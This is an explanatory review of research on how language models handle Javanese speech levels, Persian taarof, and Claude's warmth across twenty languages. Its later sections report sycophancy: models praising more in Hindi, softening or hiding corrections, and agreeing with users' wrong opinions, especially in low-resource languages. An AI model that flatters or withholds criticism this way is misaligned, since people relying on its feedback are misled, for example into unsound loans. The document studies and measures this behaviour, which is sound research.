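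The main evidence that models fall back on the plainest form comes from *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems in Javanese?* (Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven general-purpose models. One result complicates this, because GPT-4o often mistakes ordinary politeness for the most respectful style when it labels sentences that people wrote.

### Four levels, two choices

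Javanese speakers today mainly distinguish four levels of speech. The example is a command from the study's data, "Bring that orange!"

| Level | Example | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | *Nggawaa jeruk kuwi!* | to equals and people of lower status |
| Ngoko alus | *Panjenengan ngampil jeruk kuwi!* | to someone close who is owed some respect |
| Krama | *Sampeyan mbekta jeram menika!* | to strangers and people of higher status |
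| Krama alus | *Panjenengan ngampil jeram menika!* | to people of much higher status, or in very formal settings |

The four examples combine two choices: whether to use ngoko or krama vocabulary, and whether to add honorific words. "That orange" is *jeruk kuwi* in both ngoko levels and *jeram menika* in both krama levels. The honorific words *panjenengan* ("you") and *ngampil* ("bring") appear in both alus levels. *Language Propriety in Javanese* (Poedjosoedarmo, 2017) explains that respectful krama suggests distance, while ngoko with honorific words, or ngoko alus, lets a speaker be respectful and intimate at once.

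In one of the study's scenarios, two friends talk about what one friend's father ate that day. They would normally use ngoko with each other, but here they are expected to use ngoko alus out of respect for the father.

About 93 per cent of Javanese vocabulary is the same at every speech level, according to *Deriving categorical and continuous properties of Javanese speech levels* (Davis, 2021). But the words that change include very common ones, such as "eat", "house" and "already", so a speaker can seldom avoid choosing a level.

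### Recognizing the levels

Farhansyah and colleagues collected 4,024 example sentences from a dictionary of speech levels and three books on the subject. They took each sentence's level from its source, and native speakers checked the scanned text. The researchers set four tasks: naming a sentence's level, rewriting it at another level, translating it to or from Indonesian, and writing a conversation.

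On the first task, GPT-4o was the most accurate of the seven models, at 53.5 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.7 per cent. Two of the models scored below 35.3 per cent, the accuracy of always answering "ngoko".

The levels are fairly easy to tell apart. A simple program that uses a dictionary to count the words belonging to each level scored 88 per cent. The best classifier, a small Javanese language model that the researchers trained on four fifths of the sentences, scored 95.7 per cent on the rest. Some of those test sentences had counterparts in the training data with the same meaning at another level, but the score was still 93.1 per cent when the researchers kept all versions of a sentence in the same set. The general models had no labelled examples to learn from, so the comparison is uneven, but these results show that the wording contains enough information to identify the level.

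GPT-4o's errors follow a clear pattern. The number of times it used each label follows from the published figures:

labels used = actual sentences × recall ÷ precision

| Level | Actual sentences | GPT-4o's labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngoko | 1,419 | about 1,660 | 78% | 91% |
| Ngoko alus | 590 | 0 | – | 0% |
| Krama | 1,414 | about 690 | 54% | 26% |
| Krama alus | 601 | about 1,660 | 30% | 82% |

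GPT-4o correctly labelled most of the krama alus sentences, but only because it used that label nearly three times as often as it should have. It must have applied the label to more than half of the ordinary krama sentences. It never used the label ngoko alus, and classified 44 per cent of the ngoko alus sentences as krama alus and 31 per cent as ngoko. The confusion with krama alus would make sense if GPT-4o relied on honorific words such as *panjenengan* and gave little weight to the plain words around them.

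The models favoured different speech levels. Sailor2, a model for Southeast Asian languages, labelled nearly nine in ten sentences as ngoko, while Google's Gemma 2 labelled about seven in ten as krama. Farhansyah and colleagues describe a strong tendency among the models to choose ngoko, and cite Gemini's 90 per cent precision on ngoko as a particularly clear sign of it. But high precision is evidence against overuse, and Gemini used the label about 1,260 times, less often than it should have.

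### Writing at a level named in the prompt

Choosing the right level only helps if the model can write in it. In the rewriting and translation tasks, the prompt specified the level, so the models only had to produce it. The researchers scored the results with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of words a text shares with a reference version.

GPT-4o scored 27.8 BLEU when translating from Indonesian into ngoko, and between 14 and 16 for each of the other three levels. A model can also get a low BLEU score by choosing acceptable words that differ from the reference translation, so the gap between levels is more informative than the scores themselves.

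The researchers compared each model's rewrites with the original sentences left unchanged. GPT-4o did much better than the unchanged sentences when it turned ngoko into krama, scoring 22.9 against 10.1, but worse when it turned ngoko into ngoko alus, scoring 23.7 against 30.3. The five smaller models scored below 2 on every kind of rewriting.

One of GPT-4o's attempts falls between speech levels. The prompt called for a krama alus version of a ngoko sentence asking what shampoo someone uses to make their hair smell so nice. GPT-4o changed "your" to the honorific *panjenengan* but kept the plain verb *nganggo* ("use"), where the reference has the honorific *ngagem*. A teacher would recognize the courtesy but notice that it was inconsistent.

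### Writing conversations

The fourth task is the closest to ordinary use, because the model had to work out the speech level itself. The researchers wrote 160 scenarios, each with two roles, a situation and usually a statement of who had the higher status. For example, a grandchild handing a grandmother her glasses should use krama alus, and the grandmother should answer in ngoko. The model wrote one line for each speaker. The small trained classifier identified the level of each line, and the researchers compared it with the level they expected.

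The table shows the percentage of lines at the expected level, with and without written hints about when to use each level. The last row is calculated from the number of scenarios that called for ngoko. SahabatAI is a family of models adapted for Indonesian and local languages.

| Model | First speaker | Second speaker | First, with hints | Second, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.1 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
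| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 46.3 | 60.0 | 42.5 | 60.6 |
| Sailor2 8B | 48.8 | 58.1 | 45.0 | 56.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5 | 58.1 | 41.3 | 58.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.6 | 55.0 | 42.5 | 60.0 |
| SahabatAI (Llama) | 41.9 | 57.5 | 41.3 | 57.5 |
| SahabatAI (Gemma) | 41.3 | 58.8 | 43.1 | 58.8 |
| Always using ngoko | 43.1 | 60.6 | 43.1 | 60.6 |

None of the models did clearly better than a program that wrote every line in ngoko. With 160 scenarios, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, so even Sailor2's 48.8 per cent could be due to chance. Farhansyah and colleagues report that the models wrote mostly in ngoko, which similar scores alone would not prove.

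Always using ngoko would never be too respectful, but it would be too plain in 91 of the first speaker's 160 lines and in 63 of the second speaker's. Of those 91 lines, 74 called for krama alus. The second speaker's scores are higher because more of those lines called for ngoko. Farhansyah and colleagues nevertheless write that models do better for the first speaker. They may mean the three more respectful levels, since they add that the second speaker's results are better only for ngoko.

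The models did not always use ngoko. In one published sample, a grandfather gives his grandchild pocket money and tells the child to study hard. Gemini has the child answer *Inggih, Mbah. Kula badhe sregep sinau* ("Yes, Grandfather. I will study hard"), using the krama words for "yes", "I" and "will".

The scoring accepts only one speech level for each line, whereas the Bangla benchmark allowed a second answer where annotators thought it acceptable. When a teacher asks a student what he has eaten, the expected reply is in krama, so a reply in krama alus would count as wrong even though the researchers elsewhere give krama alus as the student's normal level. The single accepted answer makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but a student's reply in ngoko would still be wrong.

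Gemma 2 wrote one reply, to a stranger asking for directions, almost entirely in Indonesian, and the other models also mixed in Indonesian words. The classifier was trained only on Javanese sentences and had to assign one of the four levels to every line, so some of the lines it labelled ngoko may be Indonesian. Native speakers could settle this by reading the 320 lines each model wrote.

### Why hints did not help

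One hint, for instance, was that krama alus shows high respect for people of higher status. Of the fourteen scores, four rose, six fell and four stayed the same. Llama had the largest gain, five points for the second speaker, but this only raised its score to what it would have got by always using ngoko. Each test was run once with some randomness in the wording, so small changes mean little.

Detailed instructions improved formal letters in Bangla, but a rule about krama alus helps only a model that has the vocabulary to follow it. The translation scores suggest that these models often lacked that vocabulary.

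### How little respectful Javanese there is to learn from

Farhansyah and colleagues attribute the preference for ngoko to the text that models learn from. In eight of the nine other Javanese datasets they compared with their own, between 67 and 96 per cent of the text is ngoko. Javanese Wikipedia is 89 per cent ngoko, and the largest dataset, a speech-recognition collection of about 185,000 entries, is 75 per cent. The ninth, a collection of 1,000 sentences, is 86 per cent krama. Krama alus makes up no more than 5 per cent of any of the nine.

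They summarize the balance of each dataset with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of text at level i. H is 0 if all the text is at one level and 2 if the four levels are equally common. Their collection scores 1.87 and Javanese Wikipedia 0.64.

An equal split is useful for training a classifier, but people do not use the speech levels equally. Ngoko is the everyday style, so a representative sample of Javanese would also contain a lot of it. One of the nine datasets has "ngoko" in its name. The paper does not explain how the researchers labelled the others, and the companies behind GPT-4o and Gemini do not publish their full training data, so the link to these models' behaviour is plausible but unproven.

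*LoraxBench* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) found a similar pattern when it tested models on tasks such as reading comprehension and translation in 20 Indonesian languages. Every model handled ngoko better than krama on every task. There was no consistent gap between the casual and formal styles of Sundanese and Madurese, two neighbouring languages whose speakers use their formal styles more often, including online. This suggests that the difficulty comes from a shortage of formal text rather than from speech levels themselves.

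A small amount of suitable training text may greatly improve how well a model handles krama. Yuliawati, Alfina and Budi (2025), in *From Corpus to Benchmark*, took three models whose Javanese training data was mostly or entirely ngoko and trained them further on 1,000 pairs of Indonesian and krama sentences. They report that the models could then translate krama well.

### A partial retest in 2026

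The seven models are now old, and no one appears to have published a rerun of the conversations on a newer one. *Evaluating Machine Translation Models and LLMs for Indonesian–Javanese Translation Across Speech Levels* (Prayoga, Ermawan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. It tested a more recent version of Gemini on translating 500 Indonesian sentences from the same collection for each of three levels, with the level specified. The model scored 43.0 for ngoko, 24.9 for krama and 42.8 for krama alus. In the earlier study, Gemini 1.5 Pro had scored 16.8, 14.9 and 7.1.

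The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because the prompts and the selected sentences differed. The collection had also been public for some time, so the newer model may have seen the answers in training. Even so, the gain in krama alus is large. Ordinary krama is still the weak point, as it was when GPT-4o labelled sentences. The test did not include ngoko alus.

Prayoga and colleagues also trained two translation systems on the collection, but the results look unreliable. One system's scores are identical to six decimal places before and after training. The 3,434 training sentences and 1,500 test sentences, which are supposed to be separate, add up to more than the whole collection.

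Even if newer models can write krama alus on request, they may not use it without being told to. A translation test that specifies the speech level in the prompt cannot measure whether they do.

### The rules and present-day usage

The expected levels in these tests follow the rules that Javanese parents and schoolbooks teach. Poedjosoedarmo calls his account of those rules an ideal and notes that some young people who consider themselves modern disregard them. *One Country, 700+ Languages* (2022) reports that not every Javanese speaker understands krama and that the number who can use it is falling. Aji and Cohn add that formal Javanese can feel awkward in daily life. A grandchild who answers in ngoko may therefore break the taught rules without surprising the family.

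Krama still carries social meaning, even for people speaking another language. FISIP UBB's *Preserving Social Harmony*, a summary of research from an Indonesian university faculty, describes webinar participants who inserted krama into sentences that were mostly Indonesian. Someone writing to a future father-in-law may want a model's help because they are no longer confident in their own krama, and a model that rarely produces it would be of little use to them.

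The traditional rules allow a chatbot more flexibility in its own conversations than the four levels suggest. Poedjosoedarmo advises speakers to use Indonesian when they are unsure of someone's status, and to switch to a simpler, mixed style with someone who speaks high krama poorly. Speakers should also avoid using ngoko with someone who insists on speaking krama to them. By that rule, it is rude for a chatbot to answer a krama message in ngoko, whatever the user's assumed age or rank.

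## Persian taarof: replies that sound polite and break the rules of politeness

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might reply, "That's very kind, thank you so much!" and get out without paying. An Iranian passenger would recognize the offer as a courtesy and insist on paying, as the driver expects. The visitor has thanked the driver warmly and sincerely, but has accepted a free ride that the driver probably did not mean to give.

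The driver's offer is an example of *taarof*, a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often say something other than what they mean. Hosts repeat offers that guests have refused, and people decline gifts while the giver insists. Javanese speech levels govern vocabulary, but taarof governs what a speaker offers, refuses or insists on, so a model can choose courteous words and still give the wrong reply.

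*We Politely Insist* (Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on situations like the taxi ride. Where Iranian custom calls for taarof, the models replied appropriately only 34 to 42 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for native Persian speakers. In these errors, the models under-apply taarof, even when their replies sound friendly.

### How TaarofBench works

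Sadr and colleagues drew 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources and wrote short scenarios around them. GPT-4 then produced two variations of each scenario, and five native speakers reviewed the results. The finished benchmark, TaarofBench, has 450 scenarios. The paper gives the number of original scenarios as both 100 and 150, but with two variations of each, only 150 would produce 450.

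Each prompt describes a place in Iran, gives the model and the user a role, and ends with something the user says. The model writes the next line. In one scenario, a boss gets up to pour coffee and asks an employee, played by the model, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first.

Taarof is expected in 70 per cent of the scenarios and would be out of place in the other 30 per cent. In one scenario where it would be out of place, an employee brings everyone at a meeting a traditional drink from their culture and offers one to the CEO, who could seem disrespectful by declining. A model therefore cannot pass the test by refusing every first offer.

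GPT-4 also marked the replies. It read the scenario, the model's reply and a description of the expected behaviour, then judged whether the reply met the expectation, yes or no. On a random sample of 50 replies, it agreed with human judgements 94 per cent of the time. This suggests that GPT-4 can apply the expectations it receives, but it doesn't show that the expectations are right. The benchmark relies on its sources and its five reviewers for that.

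For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native Persian speakers, eleven were not Iranian, and eleven were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family while living in another country. The published percentages are consistent with 20 of the 30 scenarios calling for taarof and 10 not calling for it.

### How the models and people did

| Group | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
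|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, the small 8B version of Llama 3, and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. Llama 3 scored highest in scenarios where taarof was expected, at 41.7 per cent, but the differences between models are small. With roughly 310 such scenarios, each score has a margin of error of at least five percentage points.

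A model that knew nothing of taarof and simply answered directly would do well on the scenarios in the last column, so the high scores there do not show that the models knew when to avoid the custom. The non-Iranians got 81.8 per cent of these scenarios right, and their results closely resemble the models' in both columns. Sadr and colleagues see the models' pattern as a bias towards Western-style directness.

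The comparison with people is inexact because the models answered all 450 scenarios and each group of people was small. But the gap of 40 percentage points between native speakers and the best model is too large for those differences to explain.

The models did best with gifts and worst with requests and compliments. Declining a gift at first is also customary in Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette, so Sadr and colleagues suggest that the models saw more examples of it in training. Taarof calls for playing down a compliment, but when a fellow student praised the handwriting of Llama 3's character, the model thanked the student and explained how much it had been practising.

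Some of the correct replies gave the wrong reasons. In one scenario, a female friend offers to pay for dinner. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that in "our culture" the man covers the meal. The prompt did not identify GPT-4o's character as a man.

To measure the effect of gender, the researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether a character was a man or a woman. GPT-4o gave the expected response 43.6 per cent of the time with women and 30.9 per cent with men, and Claude 3.5 Haiku had a similar gap. Research cited in the paper suggests Iranians may use more taarof with women, so part of the gap could reflect real usage. But the expected behaviour in these scenarios was the same for both sexes, so a model that relies on gender stereotypes will wrongly let male friends pay.

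### Why a politeness score misses the problem

Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a classifier from Intel that sorts text into four levels of politeness. It rated 84.5 per cent of the replies as polite or somewhat polite, while only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations. Even if every appropriate reply also counted as polite, a large share must have been polite and wrong:

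84.5% − 41.7% = 42.8%

In one example, a coworker offers to share some lunch, and Llama 3 responds with thanks, an eager acceptance, and a question about what there is. Most English speakers would find this reply charming, but in Iran the coworker would expect at least one refusal before an acceptance.

The classifier may have been working properly, since accepting lunch gratefully is polite by ordinary English standards. The danger is that a developer might use a score like this to test or train a model's politeness in Persian, and the visitor's reply to the taxi driver would probably score high.

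### What changes when the prompt is in Persian

All five models did better at taarof when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent. GPT-4o gained 33.1 percentage points, Claude 3.5 Haiku 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0.

The larger models evidently had some knowledge of taarof that they failed to use in English, even though the English prompts said that the scene was in Iran. Removing the country from those prompts barely affected these models, so mentioning it had probably done little to shape their replies. Llama 3 relied more on the mention of Iran and lost 11.7 points without it.

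This matters for people who need help with taarof but do not write in Persian. A heritage speaker who asks in English how to answer an Iranian aunt's invitation may get a worse suggestion than a native speaker who asks in Persian and needs less help.

Prompting in Persian could also make a model over-apply taarof. If the model refused everything, its score would rise where taarof is expected, but it would also turn down the employee's traditional drink. The paper's written results don't show whether this happened, because they include Persian scores only for scenarios that call for taarof. An appendix chart covers the other scenarios, but the paper doesn't discuss them.

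For the larger models, any such cost is unlikely to outweigh the benefit across the benchmark as a whole. Given the 70–30 split, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on the other scenarios would have to fall by about 75 points to cancel its gain:

32.0 × 0.7 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 75

For Llama 3, a 30-point drop would be enough. Everyday life may also have a different mix of situations, where unwanted refusals would matter more.

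### Training a model to use taarof

Sadr and colleagues tried three ways of improving Llama 3. The simplest was to put 12 worked examples in the prompt. The other two trained the model on 345 scenarios and tested it on another 105.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on scenarios paired with good replies and learns to produce similar replies. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) gives the model both a good and a bad reply to each scenario, and trains it to make the good one more likely relative to the bad one. DPO therefore also uses examples of what to avoid, such as accepting an invitation at once.

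| Llama 3 on the test scenarios | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| With 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| After DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

Where taarof was expected, twelve examples helped almost as much as supervised fine-tuning. DPO did much better, reaching 79.5 per cent, which Sadr and colleagues describe as approaching the native speakers' level. That is probably too generous, because the percentages imply only 78 test scenarios of this type, and the same model scored just 68.4 per cent on the ones it had trained on. Models usually do better on material they have already seen, so the test result may be partly luck. Combining the two sets gives about 71 per cent.

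After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 93.5 per cent on its training scenarios but 59.0 per cent on new ones, which suggests that it had memorized many of the replies without learning when to use them.

Neither method clearly led the model to overuse taarof. After DPO, it correctly handled 19 of the 27 test scenarios that didn't call for taarof, compared with 17 before, while its accuracy on similar training scenarios fell by less than a percentage point. Twenty-seven scenarios are too few to rule out a moderate increase in unwanted taarof.

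Another reason for caution is that GPT-4 wrote two thirds of the scenarios and some of the training replies, then marked the results. The researchers filtered the training replies by hand, but a model trained partly on GPT-4's version of taarof might still get higher marks from GPT-4 than from Iranians. In one scenario, a friend at a movie theater offers to buy the popcorn, and the trained model objects, "You're a guest in our home." This counted as a success, although the reply imitates the insistence of taarof but gets the setting wrong. Blind ratings by Iranians would show how often such mistakes are counted as successes.

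The approach is spreading to other customs. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) covers dozens of social behaviours, including how to refuse an offer and thank a host.

### More Persian text is not enough

Training on general Persian text seems to help much less than training on taarof. Dorna had extra Persian training, yet it scored one point below the original Llama 3 when both answered in English.

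Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat (2026), in *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models*, found that such training can even make a model less discerning. Their benchmark covers 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. In one pair of scenes, an elderly aunt enters a room, and her younger relatives stand up in one scene and greet her from their seats in the other. The model must decide whether the relatives in each scene followed Persian tradition.

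Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63 per cent of the appropriate behaviour and rejected 73 per cent of the violations. Dorna2 is a version of the model with further Persian training, which mainly made it more likely to say yes. It accepted 91 per cent of the appropriate behaviour but rejected only 30 per cent of the violations. Its average over the two was about 61 per cent, compared with 68 for Llama and 50 for a model that always answers yes.

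Sakhaeirad and colleagues suggest that Persian texts usually mention customs with approval, so models learn to approve of anything that sounds traditional. That is plausible, but they did not examine the training data. They also tested only seven models, all small, so larger ones may behave differently.

No published test appears to cover taarof replies from the leading models of late 2026. In *TARAZ* (2026), Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on short-answer questions about Persian culture. A model that answers such questions correctly may still not behave accordingly. The small models that Sakhaeirad and colleagues tested scored 21 points lower on average when applying cultural knowledge to a situation than when only recalling facts.

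*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticizes TaarofBench as too narrow to measure how well a model fits a culture in general. The criticism is fair, but this narrowness makes the benchmark useful here, because broader tests can miss errors in ordinary conversation.

### Turning a custom into a rule

Native speakers failed to give the expected reply in about 18 per cent of the scenarios that called for taarof. Some of those answers may have been careless, but others probably reflect differences in when Iranians use taarof. If so, a model with a perfect score would be following the written expectations more strictly than Iranians do. After supervised fine-tuning, Llama 3 scored above the native speakers' average on the scenarios it was trained on, but this is weak evidence that it understood taarof better than they did.

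The scoring accepts many wordings, because an expectation such as "decline at first" describes a type of behaviour. But each scenario has only one expectation. One of the paper's sources notes that Persian speakers sometimes reject the ritual at the outset to relieve the pressure and invite an honest answer. A frank yes might be welcome between close friends.

The number of refusals the custom requires is also unclear. According to Sakhaeirad and colleagues, a guest refuses food twice and accepts the third offer, but the expected response in TaarofBench is usually only an initial refusal. *NORMCRAFT* (2026), which prompts models to state cultural norms, includes a question about the "conventional two-step manner" of answering a host in Iran. A real guest presumably also considers how well they know the host and whether the offer seems sincere. Sakhaeirad and colleagues acknowledge that a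 single standard interpretation may overlook differences between regions, classes and generations.

TaarofBench cannot show whether a model would end the taarof at the right point, because each conversation ends after one reply. A model that would refuse every offer of coffee from the boss gets the same mark as one that would accept the second offer. Longer conversations would reveal the difference, especially if Iranians of different ages and backgrounds judged whether each reply was acceptable.

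Following the rule too strictly could also be harmful. In one scenario, a boss suggests taking the team out for sushi, and the model plays an employee with a seafood allergy. The fine-tuned Llama 3 replied that it would choose a sushi restaurant without seafood. This counted as a failure because the employee was expected to avoid direct requests or hold back dietary needs at first. An Iranian employee might wait for a tactful moment to mention the allergy, but a model that drafts a single reply for someone with a real allergy may have no later chance to mention it.

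## Claude in twenty languages: when a warmer manner comes with less scrutiny

The studies of Bangla, Javanese and Persian compared models with people who speak those languages. In Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, Matt Kearney and colleagues instead compared Claude's conversations across 20 languages. Claude leaned furthest towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and furthest towards rigor in English and Russian.

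The warmer manner could be harmless, since a reviewer can thank you warmly for sharing your work and still list everything wrong with it. But a reply can also seem warm because it leaves out criticism, and then the reader gets worse advice. There are hints of this in the Hindi and Arabic results, but we can't tell from them how much of it is happening.

### Putting warmth on a scale

The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task. They sampled equally across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with about 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

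The researchers took their list of values from *Values in the Wild* (2025), an earlier Anthropic study. It defines a value as any normative consideration, such as "human wellbeing" or "factual accuracy", that appears to influence a reply to a subjective question. The term therefore describes patterns in Claude's replies, not necessarily what Claude cares about. The researchers grouped the list's 3,307 values into 339 broader ones. Claude then read each conversation and marked every value as present or absent.

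Some values tend to appear together. Replies that show warmth often show encouragement too, and less often show rigor or accuracy. A statistical technique called dimensionality reduction finds such patterns and turns them into axes, with one group of values at each end. A simplified version of the warmth–rigor axis would be:

position = warm values − rigorous values − usual score for similar conversations

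Suppose a reply shows warmth, encouragement and accuracy, and replies to similar requests usually score 0.4. If warmth and encouragement each add 1 and accuracy subtracts 1, the reply's position is 2 − 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, on the warm side. The real calculation uses all 339 values and weights some far more than others.

The last term stands for the study's controls. Hindi speakers might ask for personal advice more often than Russian speakers, or be warmer themselves, and either could make Claude's replies warmer. Anthropic therefore adjusted for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. Differences that these controls do not cover, such as a user's tone, could still affect the results.

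| Axis | Typical values at each end | Languages furthest towards each end |
|---|---|---|
| Deference–caution | accommodation; harm reduction | Arabic; English |
| Warmth–rigor | encouragement; accuracy | Hindi and Arabic; English and Russian |
| Depth–brevity | nuance; compliance | English; Arabic |
| Candor–execution | intellectual honesty; results orientation | Dutch; Indonesian |

"Deference" here means accommodating what the user wants and isn't directly related to honorifics. It varied relatively little between languages, which differed most on warmth–rigor and candor–execution.

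### How big the differences are

According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, the four axes capture 15 per cent of the variation in Claude's values that remains after the controls. This figure includes differences between conversations in the same language, and language may account for very little of it. It is therefore not the share of Claude's behaviour that language explains.

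Anthropic reports the gaps between models in standard deviations, a measure of how much individual conversations vary. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.17 towards warmth and Opus 4.6 averaged 0.10 towards rigor, a gap of 0.27. If conversations' positions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Sonnet 4.6 conversation would be warmer than a randomly chosen Opus 4.6 one about 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the models were the same.

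The article's text ranks the languages but does not give the size of the gaps between them. With about 15,500 conversations per language, even a gap of 0.03 standard deviations would be statistically detectable, so a language could rank first for warmth by a margin no user would notice. If Hindi and Russian are about as far apart as those two models, the difference would be hard to see in one conversation but could matter across millions.

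### Whether "warm" means the same thing in every language

Anthropic describes Claude's warmth in Hindi and Arabic as polite language, humor and playfulness, and affirmation of people's ideas and work. In Hindi, some of the polite language may just be the formal "you", *aap*. If the labelling model treats *aap* as a sign of warmth, Hindi will score as warmer than English even when the criticism is identical. The formal "you" cannot be the whole explanation, because Russian also has one and is near the rigorous end.

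Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, labelled the conversations. To check for language bias, the researchers translated 800 conversations into eight languages, since a conversation and its translation should receive the same labels. The Decoder reports that they still could not rule out some bias.

A similar project shows how such a bias can arise. In *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), native speakers reviewed labels that another annotator had given to English translations of models' replies. Both German reviewers would have rejected the label "praise" for some adjectives, such as *praxisnah* ("practical"), that had seemed complimentary in English.

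### One business plan in two languages

Anthropic gives the hypothetical example of two people who ask for feedback on the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, and get different impressions of its quality. The researchers compared averages over many different requests and did not submit the same plan in both languages.

Suppose the plan is for a bakery that can repay its loan only if sales double every year, and the owner gives no reason to expect that. In Russian, Claude points out that the forecast is unsupported and that the bakery will probably default if sales grow more slowly. The reply is rigorous and accurate but not warm, so it scores −2 on the simplified scale before any adjustment.

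In Hindi, Claude might praise the owner's effort, encourage them to keep going, and then make the same two criticisms. The reply now has two warm values and two rigorous ones, so it scores 0, even though Claude's judgement is the same.

Claude might instead call the plan promising and say that the forecast is optimistic, without mentioning the loan. This reply also scores 0, because it has one warm value and one rigorous one. But the judgement is softer, and the owner is more likely to borrow money the bakery cannot repay.

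A position on the axis cannot distinguish these two Hindi replies. Anthropic's descriptions of typical behaviour are more informative. In English and Russian, Claude challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. If it does these things less in Hindi, its replies differ in substance as well as wording.

However, the tasks were subjective and had no answer key, so the study cannot show whether Hindi speakers received too little criticism or English speakers too much. Some Claude.ai users have commented that Opus 4.7, the most cautious of the three models, hedges more than other models.

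A direct test would use the same plan, with deliberate faults, in every language and ask readers which faults they noticed. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) counts cases in which a model agrees with the user in one language but disagrees or stays neutral in all the others, a measure that researchers could adapt. For the bakery, they would count faults that Claude mentions in every language except one.

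### When polite wording hides a correction

*Pushback in a Haystack* comes close to such a test, although Claude was not among its seven models. The researchers turned exam questions into false statements and translated their prompts into English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for study resources about it or a professor asked for academic papers, so the model could respond without mentioning the error.

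The researchers labelled individual phrases instead of giving each reply one overall mark. "This statement is factually incorrect" counts as an explicit refutation, while "I would like to correct one small thing", from a Hindi reply, counts as an indirect one. They labelled praise and confirmation separately.

The models pushed back in 65.3 per cent of their replies to students and professors. In Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba, most of the replies that pushed back did so only indirectly. Five of the seven models gave the most praise in Hindi, which fits Anthropic's finding. The false statements were the same in every language, so the extra praise cannot be due to Hindi speakers bringing better ideas.

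In an experiment with 300 people, the researchers found that readers could take a reply as neutral or even affirming when it contained a correction. A courteous reply can therefore leave the reader with the wrong belief even when its judgement is right. Many replies made this misreading easy by mixing pushback with affirmation, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did 60.1 per cent of the time, and models tended to put the affirmation first.

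A Hindi speaker who is used to indirect criticism may fully understand "one small thing." The extra praise is harder to explain as adaptation to local norms. Sociolinguists cited in the paper describe compliments as common in American English and more constrained in South and East Asia, so the models may be overusing praise in Hindi. The wider evidence on Hindi is also mixed. The paper cites Palnitkar and colleagues (2025), who found that models corrected false health claims more often in Hindi than in English.

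### Whether warmth itself makes a model less critical

Neither study shows that a warm manner causes a softer judgement, because the two could simply occur together. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* reports a more direct test, in which researchers trained several models to be warmer and compared them with the originals. The warm models were about 40 per cent more likely to reinforce a user's incorrect beliefs, and the effect was strongest when the user expressed sadness. They did almost as well as the originals on two standard benchmarks, so the training had not simply damaged them.

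*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) describes models trained on replies that had been rewritten to sound warmer. The rewriting instructions required every factual detail to stay the same, but the models still became less accurate.

This is good evidence that warmth can reduce scrutiny, but the instructions called for a particular kind of warmth, with reassurance, validation and a relaxed, informal style, as if to a trusted friend. Honorifics usually create distance, so a model that used more of them might be no less frank. The experiment also does not show that Claude became warmer in Hindi for the same reason.

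### Agreement with wrong opinions in 38 languages

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with a user's opinion even when it is wrong. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, measured it in six open models and 38 languages. They sorted the languages into high-resource, low-resource and "zero-shot" tiers. The zero-shot tier contains five languages, including Khmer and Lao, that are nearly absent from the data used to train models to follow instructions.

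The models did not write anything. Each prompt came with two fixed replies, and the researchers checked which one the model considered more probable. One prompt, for example, claims that eating only meat is best for everyone. The first reply agrees, and the second explains that most scientists favour a balanced diet. A model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments, and each reply's score is the average log-probability of its tokens:

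score = (1/N) × Σ log P(token)

N is the number of tokens, and each probability depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. If the agreeing reply scored higher, it counted as sycophantic.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
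| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
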